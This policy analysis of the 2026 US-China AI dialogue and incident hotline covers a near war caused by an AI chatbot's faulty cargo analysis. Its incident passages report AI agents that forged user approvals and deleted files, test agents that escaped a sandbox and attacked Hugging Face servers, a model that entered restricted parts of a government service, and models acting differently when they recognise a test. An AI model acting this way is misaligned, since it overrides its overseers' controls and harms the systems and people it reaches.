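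The first version would cover an AI system that picks a single target or steers a single drone. The narrower versions would leave both governments free to automate everything below the level of a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control," the idea in the 2024 nuclear statement, because an officer who spends a few seconds approving a long list of targets drawn up by an AI system is still involved in the decision.

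Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the agreement publicly. The closest Chinese statement is Xi's remark in September that AI should stay "always under human control," reported in China's summary of his Washington talks (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Xi also told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Those remarks concern AI in general, and the 2024 statement concerns nuclear weapons. Neither commits China to anything about conventional forces.

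China's silence on the Shenzhen commitment could mean more than one thing. The White House has already announced one agreement that Chinese officials did not repeat, because Beijing never adopted the American name for the technology. When Bessent announced an emergency line for AI incidents, China's foreign ministry referred questions to the responsible department, and the commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held talks, but the Chinese statement of 26 September did include the line. For now, the only evidence of the Shenzhen commitment is what American officials have said about it.

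### The cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act on the report, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN investigation that disclosed the episode on 18 September.

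The report was wrong. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The quote in that headline came from one of CNN's sources. CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Huxiu's retelling adds that aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was flawed. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter.

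Neither government has publicly linked the near miss to the incident channel. Huxiu suggests a link because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks and eight days before the agreement. But Reuters had already reported plans for AI talks in July, so CNN's story cannot have prompted the talks, though it may have strengthened the case for an alert line. American officials would also have known about the near miss for months and could have had it in mind when they planned the talks.

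The channel probably would not have helped in the spring. A government sends a warning when it knows something has gone wrong, and the officers preparing to board the ship believed their information was right. The channel could have helped only if they had used it to ask Beijing about the cargo, and then the value of the answer would have depended on how much they trusted it.

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose the officers think there is a 60 per cent chance that the cargo is nuclear. Beijing will certainly deny it if it is false, and will deny it with probability *d* if it is true. After a denial, the officers should put the chance that the cargo is nuclear at

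0.6d / (0.6d + 0.4)

If they expect Beijing to lie 30 per cent of the time, a denial lowers their estimate from 60 to 31 per cent. If they expect it to lie 90 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 57 per cent, so they learn little by asking. Ideological language could do harm here, because an officer who has learned that communist governments always lie will set *d* close to 1. But an officer with no opinion about communism would also expect a state caught smuggling nuclear parts to deny it. Evidence, such as an inspection of the containers, would help more than a change of tone, because the estimate would then depend much less on Beijing's honesty.

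### What the channel lacks

Neither government has published the details needed to use the channel. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public materials did not specify who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in September that the channel was still at the concept stage, according to Huxiu.

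Finance officials arranged the channel, but within hours of an AI incident a government may also need engineers to explain what a model did and people with authority over the armed forces to stop anyone from retaliating. The Chinese foreign ministry's habit of referring questions elsewhere suggests that Beijing, too, may not have settled who is responsible.

The threshold for reporting is harder to agree on. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 1,664 incidents in which AI systems escaped control in 2026 up to 9 August, including 306 in July, according to Huxiu. Typically, software agents forged a user's approval or deleted files while pretending to be the user, and most incidents did no real damage. Reporting every incident would have meant about ten warnings a day in July, and officials would soon have stopped reading them.

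American press reports described by Huxiu put the threshold much higher, at incidents that could seriously threaten national security. Their examples were sabotage by an out-of-control AI system, incidents involving weapons of mass destruction, leaks of technology and attacks on critical infrastructure. The cargo ship incident is the only publicly known AI error that nearly brought American forces into a confrontation with China, but it might not have qualified, because the chatbot was under control and gave a bad answer that people believed.

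Someone also has to decide whether an incident meets the threshold. Huxiu argues that China would not accept an American definition, because Washington could then demand reports whenever it liked. Both governments at least appeal to reciprocity. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (May 2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi wanted relations to rest on "fairness and reciprocity." But if each side judges its own incidents, each can decide that its failures fall just below the threshold.

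Bessent described a line on which each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. That leaves a gap for open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, officials in Beijing could reasonably say they knew nothing about it.

The governments have also not said what anyone must do after a warning. Suppose an American company tells Washington that its agents have escaped from a test and are attacking Chinese servers, and Washington tells Beijing. Chinese officials might want to see the company's logs or know how soon it could shut the agents down. They might also suspect that the warning was a cover for a deliberate attack. According to Huxiu, a similar escape happened in July, when about 700 OpenAI test agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked servers belonging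 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Proposals for filling the gaps

Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation in California, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing should start by talking regularly, so that they have the habit before a crisis comes. They published the post as Xi's visit was ending. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Regular contact would show each side who answers and how quickly. It might also have helped in the years when Beijing withheld military contact during disputes, though officials who wanted to show displeasure could stop routine calls too.

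In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have yet to agree on which incidents deserve a warning or what each should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes. Until they do, he warns, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He cites crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example. The 1963 hotline worked without a list of reportable events, but the two leaders it connected would recognize a nuclear crisis, whereas officials might not even agree that an AI failure had happened.

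At a Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggested postponing the argument over criteria and starting with "selective sharing," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would first exchange limited information about incidents that worried them, including information already in public, and then gradually add to the arrangement. A first exchange could cover the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI has already published a 37-page report on it. Officials would find out whether they interpreted the same events in the same way, and neither government would have to reveal a secret. However, public cases are the easiest to share, and Chan himself warned that distrust could hold cooperation back.

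Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges, which would not immediately bind either side to restraint. He raised testing for loss of control, testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and building sandboxes (sealed test environments) that would contain the models. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet. He said the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need, and he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines.

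These proposals are more compatible than they appear. Officials could first discuss published incidents, list the ones they would have wanted to hear about, and use that list as a draft threshold. Following the lesson of Sverdlovsk, they could also let a government warn of a danger without describing its source.

### Did the language matter?

Biden's ideological language did not prevent the talks of 2024, even though his remark about Xi questioned the legitimacy of Xi's rule and came on the same day the two leaders agreed to talk about AI. But the Geneva meeting committed the two governments to nothing and the Lima statement committed them to very little, so neither shows that a president who spoke this way could have persuaded Xi to accept inspections.

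Trump's talk of dominance did not prevent the September 2026 agreement either, though it may have limited it. According to The Straits Times, he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is fairly direct evidence that positional rivalry held him back, though he may also have had other reasons, since many American companies opposed new rules. By November he was speaking of "joint guardrails" with Xi, so his objection was not absolute.

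Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, supported dialogue but set a different limit, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control." This objection would apply equally if China were a democracy. Stan adds that the United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Both governments kept competing while they talked. The table sets some of the main steps of 2026 side by side.

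| Date | Steps towards agreement | Steps in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | | Three American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
| 20 September | Officials hold AI talks in New York | Greer says chip export controls are not on the agenda |
| 26 September | Governments announce the dialogue and the channel | |
| 16 November | | The Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips |
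| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |

The 8 September accusation against the six companies, which included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day, and He Lifeng still met the American officials in New York less than two weeks later. The November chip rules covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, and came three days before Trump met Xi.

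Keeping these disputes away from the safety talks probably helped. The American and Soviet navies likewise left the quarrel over coastal waters out of their 1972 rules. Bessent said on 20 November that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition." In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the two will be hard to keep separate if the talks ever turn to verification, because any agreement to limit training would require each side to count the other's chips.

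### Other explanations

AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 gave both governments a reason to talk, however they described their rivalry. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before, according to Huxiu, though part of the rise may reflect better reporting. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July 2026, about a week before Reuters reported the planned dialogue. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June. These events can explain why an incident channel seemed useful, but they explain less well why the governments agreed on so little.

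China's progress in AI may also have mattered. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that China Daily cites, the best Chinese models were about 15 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9 per cent behind in May and 3 per cent behind in early October. The Stanford index compared models by their ratings in a contest where users choose the better of two answers. If one model leads another by *D* points, the chance that users prefer its answer is

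1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The leading American model scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Huxiu also reports the gap as 2.7 per cent, but that figure means little because only differences between ratings can be interpreted on this scale.

A smaller American lead could help or hinder agreement. The Soviet Union accepted naval rules once its fleet resembled the American one, and China may be more willing to discuss limits that would not keep it permanently behind. In July, Chinese commentators gave their own version of this explanation, saying that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. But a country close to losing first place may guard it more carefully, and Trump did cite the American lead as his reason for avoiding guardrails.

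Personal relations between the leaders were good. Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, described the September meeting as one of "Friendship, Strength, and Success," according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But friendship alone is a poor explanation for the talks, since the two leaders had fought a trade war the year before. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that personal diplomacy mattered, but that working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the stability more durable.

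The trade truce is the explanation that best fits the timing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing wanted to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The AI talks then took place within the trade consultations, and in September the two leaders extended the truce by two months in the same round of meetings that set up the channel. Chinese leaders may have accepted the channel partly because it required little of them and helped keep trade talks going. Bessent had as much reason to show that his negotiations were producing results.

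The next meeting between Trump and Xi may help show whether trade or something else explains the AI dialogue. They expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to decide whether the trade truce continues and settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, officials must have had reasons for the dialogue beyond trade.
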